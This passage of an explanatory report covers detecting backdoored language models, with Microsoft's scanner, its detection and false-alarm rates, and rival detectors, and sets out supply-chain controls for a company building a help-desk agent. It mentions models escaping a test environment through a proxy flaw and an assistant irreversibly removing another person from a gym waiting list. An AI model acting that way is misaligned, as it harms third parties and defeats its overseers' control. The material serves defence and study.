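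The scanner first generates 510 outputs from the model, using the same opening text but different settings for randomness and search. It then removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps fragments that recur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group for further analysis. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

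Next, the scanner cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

A low score is suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the prompt's tokens put little attention on the candidate, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes predictable. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

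Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. For fixed-sentence backdoors, it gives the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If adding a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks, runs an automatic code checker on the results, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

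The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's sentence, but the last step assumes a type of harm. The researchers also weighted the score differently for the two types: predictability counted most for fixed sentences, and attention counted most for insecure code. They did not test a backdoor that makes an agent call a tool. They say others could add further tests. The pump manufacturer's test might check whether a candidate makes the assistant request a tool call that it doesn't otherwise make.

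### Detection rates and cost

The researchers poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The training methods included adjusting all the weights and training adapters.

| Model | Fixed sentence: found | Insecure code: found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | – |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
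| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and the same target sentence. The 88% result therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, but is weaker evidence that it can find many different ones.

In two of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner lost the trigger while grouping the leaked text. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the attacker's sentence above the trigger. The scanner counted these models as clean, but an engineer who read its list of candidates might have been suspicious of a help-desk model that kept producing fragments of a hostile sentence.

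Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
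| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed, so small differences from its results mean little. ICLScan had an advantage because the researchers gave it the attacker's exact sentence.

The scanner runs the model without training it, which reduces computing time. The paper gives no running time or price. Apart from generating the 510 outputs, the computing time depends on how many candidates the leaked text produces and how long the test answers are. Checking for insecure code takes longer because the model has to write whole programs.

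### False alarms among 1,000 models

Backdoored models are probably rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. As a made-up example, suppose that one of 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. On average, the scanner would find 0.9 backdoored models and flag about 50 clean ones, so a flagged model would have less than a 2% chance of containing a backdoor.

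Bullwinkel and colleagues found no false alarms when they scanned 13 clean models, but they ran only the fixed-sentence test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown. The sample is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 13.

| Rates used | Real finds | False alarms | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored |
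|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Paper: 88% detection, no false alarms | 0.88 | 0 | 100% |
| Paper's detection rate, with the highest false-alarm rate that 13 clean results plausibly allow (21%) | 0.88 | 206 | 0.4% |

The paper's results are compatible with both the last two rows. To show the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, the researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

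One clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold because a leaked phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually alike. The scanner reports a candidate trigger with each alarm, so an engineer can put the phrase in front of new requests and read the replies. A detector that gave only a score would leave the engineer nothing to check. Checking fifty false alarms would be a nuisance for a model hub, and might take a few days.

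The check is harder when the suspected behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, because strings unrelated to a backdoor can also cause it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared each planted trigger with some 24,000 random tokens. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the typical random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests, so a high success rate was weak evidence that a token was the trigger. The test also included the trigger among the candidates, which a real defender couldn't do without already knowing it.

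For the pump manufacturer, a clean scan would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500 at the invented rates. This holds only for the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find.

### Backdoors that the scanner suits less well

Microsoft reports that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Open-ended behaviour is harder to detect, and the scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify its own model. The experiments covered only text models and mostly used fixed phrases as triggers. A trigger such as a writing style or a network address might never appear as a recurring fragment in leaked text.

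The scanner also needs the model's weights, so a company that uses a model only through a provider's online service can't scan it. The scanner doesn't repair the model, but if it recovers a trigger, the company could use that trigger to write the targeted training examples described earlier.

Other methods may cover some of these gaps. Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger tend to be among them, so a defender can learn roughly what the trigger is about without typing it. The suspect model doesn't need to have memorised its poisoned examples, but each model tested requires its own training run.

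A company can also compare a fine-tuned model with the public model it came from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the differences between the two models' weights into ranked lists of words. Their best method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one model with 4 billion parameters. They had to know that word in advance to score the method, while a company would have to notice it in the lists without knowing what to look for.

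They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. An unusual word that ranks high may therefore reflect only the subject of the fine-tuning data. A product name might rank high in the pump manufacturer's own model for the same reason.

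A program may sometimes be able to find a trigger by reading a model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. No current malware scanner is known to do this, and the result may not hold for models large enough to run a help desk.

All of these methods can miss backdoors, and Microsoft's later research gives companies another reason to keep a model's original weights for comparison. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers added a backdoor to a model by changing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that AI agents could reliably spot such changes only by comparing the model with the unmodified original.

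### Detection from an agent's behaviour

Another approach is to monitor what the agent does instead of inspecting the model. This can also cover models that a company uses through an online service. But such a detector can raise an alarm only after the trigger has arrived, perhaps while the agent is already sending data.

Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents running on six models, half of them normal and half showing malicious behaviour. A program reduced each trace to 51 measurements, such as the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the amount of data going in and out. Sanna then trained a classifier on traces from one model and tested it on all six:

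| Training of the detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| One model, tested on the other models | 49.2% |
| All six models together | 89.8% |
| All six models, with the name of the model as an extra input | 90.6% |

Half of the test traces were malicious, so random guessing would score 50%. The detectors failed on other models largely because timing varies so much between models that a pause that was suspicious in one was normal in another. Some of this variation may come from the providers' servers rather than the models, since each model ran on different hardware. Sanna recommends giving the detector the name of the model it is monitoring, but nearly all of the improvement in the table came from training on all six models.

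None of these agents had a learned backdoor. Sanna simulated poisoning by putting malicious examples in the agent's instructions or by replacing its tools with compromised ones, and did not study tampering with weights. The dataset also included only malicious traces that differed measurably from normal ones, which made detection easier. The agents in the ServiceNow experiments added a single harmful call to otherwise normal work and might have been harder to catch.

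False alarms are a problem here too. In Sanna's example, 100 of 10,000 daily sessions are malicious. The detector would catch 93 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 703 normal sessions, so only 12% of its alarms would be real. At the pump manufacturer's 500 requests a day, the same false-alarm rate would mean about 35 false alarms daily even if the assistant had no backdoor.

The manufacturer uses only one model, but it could face the problem behind the drop to 49.2% whenever it upgrades that model. Sanna advises retraining the detector after every major update. The recommended training set contains 100 normal and 100 malicious traces per model. The company could record the normal ones within a day, but it would have to stage the malicious ones itself.

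## Controls for bringing a public model and dataset into a company

No scanner can prove that a checkpoint is clean, so the pump manufacturer also needs controls that limit the harm if a bad file gets in. Suppose it starts again with two engineers and the same plan. They will use a public checkpoint, a public dataset of help-desk conversations and 30,000 of the company's own tickets to build an IT-support agent that reads tickets and resets staff accounts.

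Official advice now covers most of this process. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from three other countries, covers training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), has classified the known attacks on AI systems, including poisoned data and models. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven other agencies, covers public models and datasets. The main document on AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the NSA and three other agencies.

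### Choosing and recording the files

Before anyone opens a file, an engineer records the publisher's account, the repository, the exact version and the date. The NSA guidance also recommends that developers of base models certify that their training data contained nothing they knew to be compromised. An unknown publisher on a model hub is unlikely to provide this certification, and it would cover only known problems. The recommendation is still a reason to prefer a developer who documents the training data.

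A hub gives every saved version of a repository its own identifier. If the engineer pins that identifier, every future download will contain the same files, which would have kept out Mir2k's later templates. Pinning doesn't remove harmful content already in the chosen version, and it also blocks later fixes. The libraries that load the model therefore need regular updates even if the model never changes. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before adding it.

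Next, the engineer computes a cryptographic hash, or digest, of each file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. If her hash matches the publisher's, the file has not changed since the publisher computed the hash. But if the publisher's hash comes from the same page as the file, an intruder who controls the account can replace both, so a hash from the publisher's own website is better evidence. NCSC-NZ also warns that a matching hash does not rule out changes made before publication.

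Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and hashes matter even more for these because anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. According to the NSA guidance, effective poisoning by this method costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. The hash of the list stays the same when the pages behind it change, so the publisher has to supply a hash for every item, and the company has to discard any item whose hash doesn't match.

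The engineer then puts the approved files in an internal store, and every other machine loads them from there. This protects the company if an intruder later takes over the publisher's account. But the internal copy stays even if the hub disables the repository, so somebody has to compare the recorded hashes with published warnings.

The store can also become a way into or out of the network. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that the models in the July incident escaped from OpenAI's test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy that was meant to restrict their network access. A proxy that fetches files on request has to connect to the internet. The pump manufacturer needs only a few models, so it can instead use a file store that has no outside connection and that an engineer fills by hand.

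At intake, the company accepts only formats that hold no code, such as Safetensors for weights and Parquet or CSV for data, and refuses custom code. NCSC-NZ says safe formats rarely have significant downsides. The company then scans the files for malware and replaces the chat template with one its engineers have read. Scanning may miss new malware, and NCSC-NZ cautions that it is hard to verify how well specialised model scanners work. NIST adds that ordinary vulnerability scanning doesn't find poisoned weights. To look for those, the company would need a weight scanner like Microsoft's.

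The manufacturer can also reduce the risk by taking only versions that have been public for at least two weeks, which gives other people time to find the obvious malware first. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k and timdedid repositories within about a week of Mir2k's first upload. A two-week wait would not have protected against the pair of models that went unnoticed for eight months, but it adds little delay to a project that will take months.

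### Loading on a machine with nothing to steal

NCSC-NZ advises companies to quarantine outside data on isolated systems and move it to internal ones only after testing. For the pump manufacturer, the isolated system can be a disposable worker, a virtual machine that the engineers create for one job and delete afterwards. It works like this:

1. The worker starts without passwords, access keys or a cloud identity, and a network rule blocks the cloud provider's metadata service.
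2. It can read the approved files but can't change them.
3. A firewall outside the worker blocks every connection except the one to the internal store.
4. The engineer opens the files, looks at the data and runs a few test prompts.
5. She writes down her findings and deletes the worker.

If code runs in step 4, it has no access to credentials and no obvious way to send anything out. A file read like the one at Hugging Face would also give an attacker almost nothing useful, because the worker holds no secrets.

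If a worker loads everything from the internal store, the firewall can block its access to the hub completely. That closes the kind of control channel the July intruders ran through Hugging Face.

Strict blocking also makes detection easier. Elastic advises keeping alerts for unexpected shells, collection of secrets and unusual connections switched on, even for approved programs. These alerts would produce many false alarms on a busy office workstation, but if a worker has no legitimate reason to contact the internet, even one attempt is worth investigating.

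Fine-tuning needs a second worker, which can't be completely empty because it has to read the company's tickets. The engineers can copy the prepared training file onto it so that it needs no key to the ticket archive. Its output is harder to protect, because malicious code on the worker could alter the weights before saving them, and the company would then copy the altered weights to its own server. The training worker should therefore load only plain formats, and the engineers should never reuse the inspection worker for training.

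Isolation has other limits. A flaw in the virtual machine software could let code escape to the host, although that is much harder than reading a key from a workstation. A learned backdoor also passes through both workers unchanged, because it doesn't need secrets or a network connection until the agent is in use.

### Training rows, secrets and tests

The NSA guidance recommends an append-only ledger of training data in which each person signs their changes. Before a training run, the software checks the ledger's certificate and stops if the check fails. A company with 30,000 tickets can start more simply by recording the source, date and name of whoever added each row, then saving the file's hash somewhere the training worker can't write to.

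These records are useful once somebody has found a problem, though they can't show whether a row is harmful. If researchers report that the public help-desk dataset contains poison, the manufacturer can find every model it trained on those rows and train replacements without them. The records also let it limit how many rows come from one outsider. If an attacker needs 100 poisoned rows and the company accepts at most ten from any one customer, the attacker has to pose as ten customers. In the ticket archive, the company's own technicians wrote the answers, which gives an outsider less control over what the model learns.

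Adding clean data may reduce ordinary errors, but the manufacturer shouldn't rely on it to remove a backdoor. If only a few examples are poisoned, the NSA suggests adding clean ones to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict this advice for backdoors, and in the German-answering experiment by Clarke and colleagues, extra clean data even caused a backdoor to emerge.

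The guidance also recommends filtering out anomalous rows, but NIST says poisoned data may be very difficult to detect in a large collection. The screening models that Boisvert and colleagues tested, for example, flagged clean recordings about as often as poisoned ones.

A simpler option is to leave the public dataset out. The manufacturer already has 30,000 tickets about its own systems, and public conversations about other companies' systems may add little. The engineers can train one version of the model with the public data and one without, then compare their scores. If the difference is small, they can omit the dataset, which removes a source of risk and saves the work of vetting it. The NSA guidance similarly advises organisations not to use data gathered automatically from the web if they lack the resources to check it.

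Before training, a program searches the tickets for passwords and keys and removes them from both the questions and the answers. Any live password it finds also needs replacing, because everyone with access to the archive could have read it. Training only on the answers further reduces what the model can repeat. Because the program works by matching patterns, it will miss a password in an unusual form, and it leaves host names and software versions in place.

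The last job at this stage is to create a set of trusted tests. Staff write a few hundred requests and the correct actions, using invented accounts, and store them where neither the publisher nor the training worker can change them. NCSC-NZ points out that a comparison is worthless if the reference data is poisoned too. The tests should use the live system's list of tools and network addresses, and vary the language, date and employee's name, though they will still miss a trigger that nobody thought of.

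For models already in use, the NSA guidance suggests that a sudden change in performance is more likely than a slow decline to indicate an attack. This is reasonable for crude tampering, but steady scores are weak evidence that a model has no learned backdoor.

### Signing the model and listing its parts

After the tests, the engineers sign the finished model. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation. A program computes the hash of every file in the bundle, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and puts the hashes in a list $M$. It then signs the list with a private key $k$ that only the signer holds:

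$$M = \{(\text{name}_i,\ H(f_i))\}, \qquad s = \text{Sign}_k(M)$$

Here $H(f_i)$ is the hash of file $f_i$, and $s$ is the signature, which the program saves in a separate file. When the assistant's server starts, it uses the matching public key to check that $s$ belongs to $M$. It then computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If an intruder has changed one character of a settings file, that file's hash no longer matches and the server does not load the model. The intruder could write a new list, but couldn't sign it without the private key.

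The signer can use the company's own key or an online identity through Sigstore, a free signing service. With an online identity, the person checking has to state whose signature they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. Otherwise, a valid signature from an attacker might pass.

A signature proves who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that they are harmless. If the checkpoint contained a backdoor, the pump manufacturer would sign it along with everything else. Signing does block a file swap between release and use by an intruder who can write to the internal store but can't reach the key. The key therefore belongs on a different machine from the store.

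Publishers' signatures also help at intake. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, so a company that starts from one of them can check its origin without relying on a hash from a web page. If the model is unsigned, the company's own signature covers only what happened to it after the company's engineers took it over. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signing as a foundation for tamper-proof records about models. Maruseac and colleagues are working with the coalition to include details such as the sources of the training data in these records.

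The release also needs a list of its components, called a software bill of materials (SBOM). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) agreed on minimum contents for an AI system's SBOM in seven groups, covering the list itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model includes its producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning the earlier model it came from. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers ordinary software, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that AI systems may need additional entries. The G7 and CISA lists are both worth following because the assistant depends on ordinary libraries as much as on its weights.

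A component list helps a company find affected machines faster when a component turns out to be unsafe, though it doesn't block anything by itself. When the Transformers flaw became public in May 2026, a company with a list could have looked up which machines had both an affected version and the kernels package, instead of inspecting each machine. The list is limited by what its author knows, and it may be impossible to confirm the lineage of a checkpoint from a stranger.

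### Tools that do little harm when misused

NIST suggests treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the application so that even output chosen by an attacker does limited damage. The pump manufacturer can apply this to account resets by giving the agent a narrow reset tool instead of a general tool for changing accounts, which would let it set anyone's password. The narrow tool accepts an employee's name, refuses requests for administrator and service accounts, and sends a reset link to the phone number in the staff directory. The agent has no access to the link and can't choose where it goes. The old password keeps working until the employee uses the link.

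A backdoor could still make this agent annoy people with links that nobody asked for, but the intruder wouldn't receive them. The agent must not be able to change phone numbers in the directory, because it could then redirect the next link.

The agent should also have access only to the ticket it is working on and a cleaned collection of past solutions, and its replies should go only to the person who opened the ticket. Otherwise a triggered agent could send an employee's details to someone outside the company.

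The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents describes an invented company, much like this one, whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company connects a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access at start-up without a proper review. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only once. The attacker can then use the agent to manage accounts and reach other agents that handle billing and refunds.

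The guidance recommends checking permission at every request and issuing credentials for powerful actions only when they are needed. At the pump manufacturer, the agent's service account would have no permanent permission to reset anything. When a reset goes ahead, the surrounding program would obtain a token that works for one account and expires after five minutes. An intruder who stole the service account's credentials at night could view some tickets but not reset accounts.

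Human approval adds another barrier. Under the guidance, the system's designers, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The approver should see the actual tool call and the original ticket, because a poisoned agent may leave the harmful part out of its summary. The approver must also confirm that the employee asked for the reset, for example by calling the number in the directory. If 30 of the 500 daily requests are resets and each check takes two minutes, approval takes an hour of work a day, and an employee who can't log in at seven in the morning has to wait for an approver to arrive.

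People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The manufacturer could require approval for every account change at first, then drop it for ordinary resets through the narrow tool if the first months go well. Changes to phone numbers or login factors would always need a person's approval. This fits the guidance's advice to increase an agent's independence in stages. However, a trial period can't rule out a backdoor set to activate later.

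The guidance is stricter in one place, where it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would exclude account resets, which is right for the general tool. But a reset with the narrow tool is arguably no riskier than the "forgot password" link on most websites.

### Logs, rollback and new credentials

The program that runs the agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent should not be able to change it. Each entry should include the original request, the exact call, the result and the approver's name. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants a person to review any request to delete logs. It acknowledges that agents' logs can become very large and repetitive, and that agents may act faster than people can follow.

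Limiting how often the agent can act gives people time to notice if it misbehaves. If it can send at most five reset links an hour and somebody checks the log every four hours, it can affect about 20 accounts before anyone looks. Without a limit, it could go through all 600 accounts in minutes. The program can also stop the agent when a reset has no matching ticket.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier signed model and its settings. The company has to keep that version ready and practise the switch. But if both versions came from the same poisoned checkpoint, rolling back won't remove the backdoor. The fallback should therefore be a model from a different publisher or, for a company of this size, a person answering tickets.

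Restoring the old model also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and then couldn't reverse the change. The case didn't involve poisoning, but it shows why an agent should need approval before taking an action that the company can't undo.

The engineers also keep a list of the credentials on each machine and the steps for replacing them. The disposable worker's list is empty, but an engineer's workstation may hold dozens of keys. If a load-time attack steals those keys, the thief can use each one until it expires or somebody replaces it.

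### Which control stops which attack

The table compares the controls against load-time code and learned backdoors. "None" means that the control has no direct effect on that route.

| Control | Load-time code | Learned backdoor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version, hash and internal copy | Blocks code added later | Blocks weights swapped later | Harm already in the approved version |
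| Formats without code; no custom code | Blocks the ordinary route | None | Flaws in the loading software |
| Malware scan and template review | Finds known malware and visible instructions | None | New malware; poisoned weights |
| Disposable worker without secrets or internet | Leaves little to steal and no easy way out | None | Escape from the worker; altered output |
| Sources recorded for every row | None | Helps remove poison after a warning | Poison that nobody has reported |
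| Secrets removed before training | None | Reduces what the model can leak | Secrets in unusual forms; other private details |
| Trusted test data | None | Finds triggers that the tests include | All other triggers |
| Signature on the finished model | Blocks files changed after signing | Blocks weights changed after signing | Harm present at signing; a stolen key |
| Component list | Finds machines with a known flaw | Finds models from a known bad source | Unknown flaws and sources |
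| Narrow tools and approval | None | Limits what the agent can do | Misleading text; careless approval |
| Protected logs, rollback and new credentials | Shortens the intruder's access | Shortens the period of harm | Damage before anyone notices |

Most of the controls applied before release target code that runs when a model or dataset is loaded, an attack the company can block directly. The strongest controls against a learned backdoor are narrow tools and approval requirements, which work even if the company never discovers that its model is poisoned.

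### What the EU AI Act requires

Nearly all the guidance described here is voluntary, and the G7 group says its minimum contents create no requirements. The EU's AI Act sets a duty on poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). It asks for solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks, and doesn't mention hashes, signatures or isolated workers.

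These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, covers security measures for high-risk systems, including measures against both kinds of poisoning.

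An agent that only answers tickets and sends reset links probably falls outside the high-risk areas. That could change if the manufacturer also used the agent to judge employees' performance from their tickets, because employment is one of the listed areas. The manufacturer should get legal advice before adding such a feature.

### Where a small company should start

NCSC-NZ leaves each organisation to set its own priorities according to its risks. With two engineers, the pump manufacturer can't do everything at once, and some measures require far more resources than others. Pinning a version, for example, takes one line in a settings file. NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers, but acknowledges that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

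The narrow tools and the approval step should come first. They protect against a learned backdoor even if nobody finds it, and they also limit prompt injection and honest mistakes. Much of the work is deciding what the agent doesn't need. The main drawback is the daily hour of approvals, which the company can reduce later.

The next control is an isolated worker that loads files in plain formats, with current libraries and no custom code. Engineers need it before they download anything, because an attack on a workstation can succeed on the first day, before there is any agent to restrict. Setup might take a day or two, and each later use adds a few minutes. The worker loads its files from the internal store, so pinning, hashes and the internal copy are part of the same work.

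The company should remove secrets from the tickets before the first training run, because the only sure way to remove them from the model afterwards is to retrain it without them. Before any employee uses the agent, the company should also have logs the agent can't change and a tested way to switch it off.

Signing can wait while the same two engineers build the model and run the server, as long as they compare hashes by hand. Signing becomes worthwhile once other people or automated systems move models between machines. The component list can start as a one-page document. Weight scanning and further training to remove possible backdoors come last, because they take specialist time and a clean result wouldn't justify wider permissions.

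The company should also consider whether it needs an agent for resets. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider simpler, potentially lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. A self-service page can send the same reset links without a language model, so the agent would only need to read tickets and draft replies.
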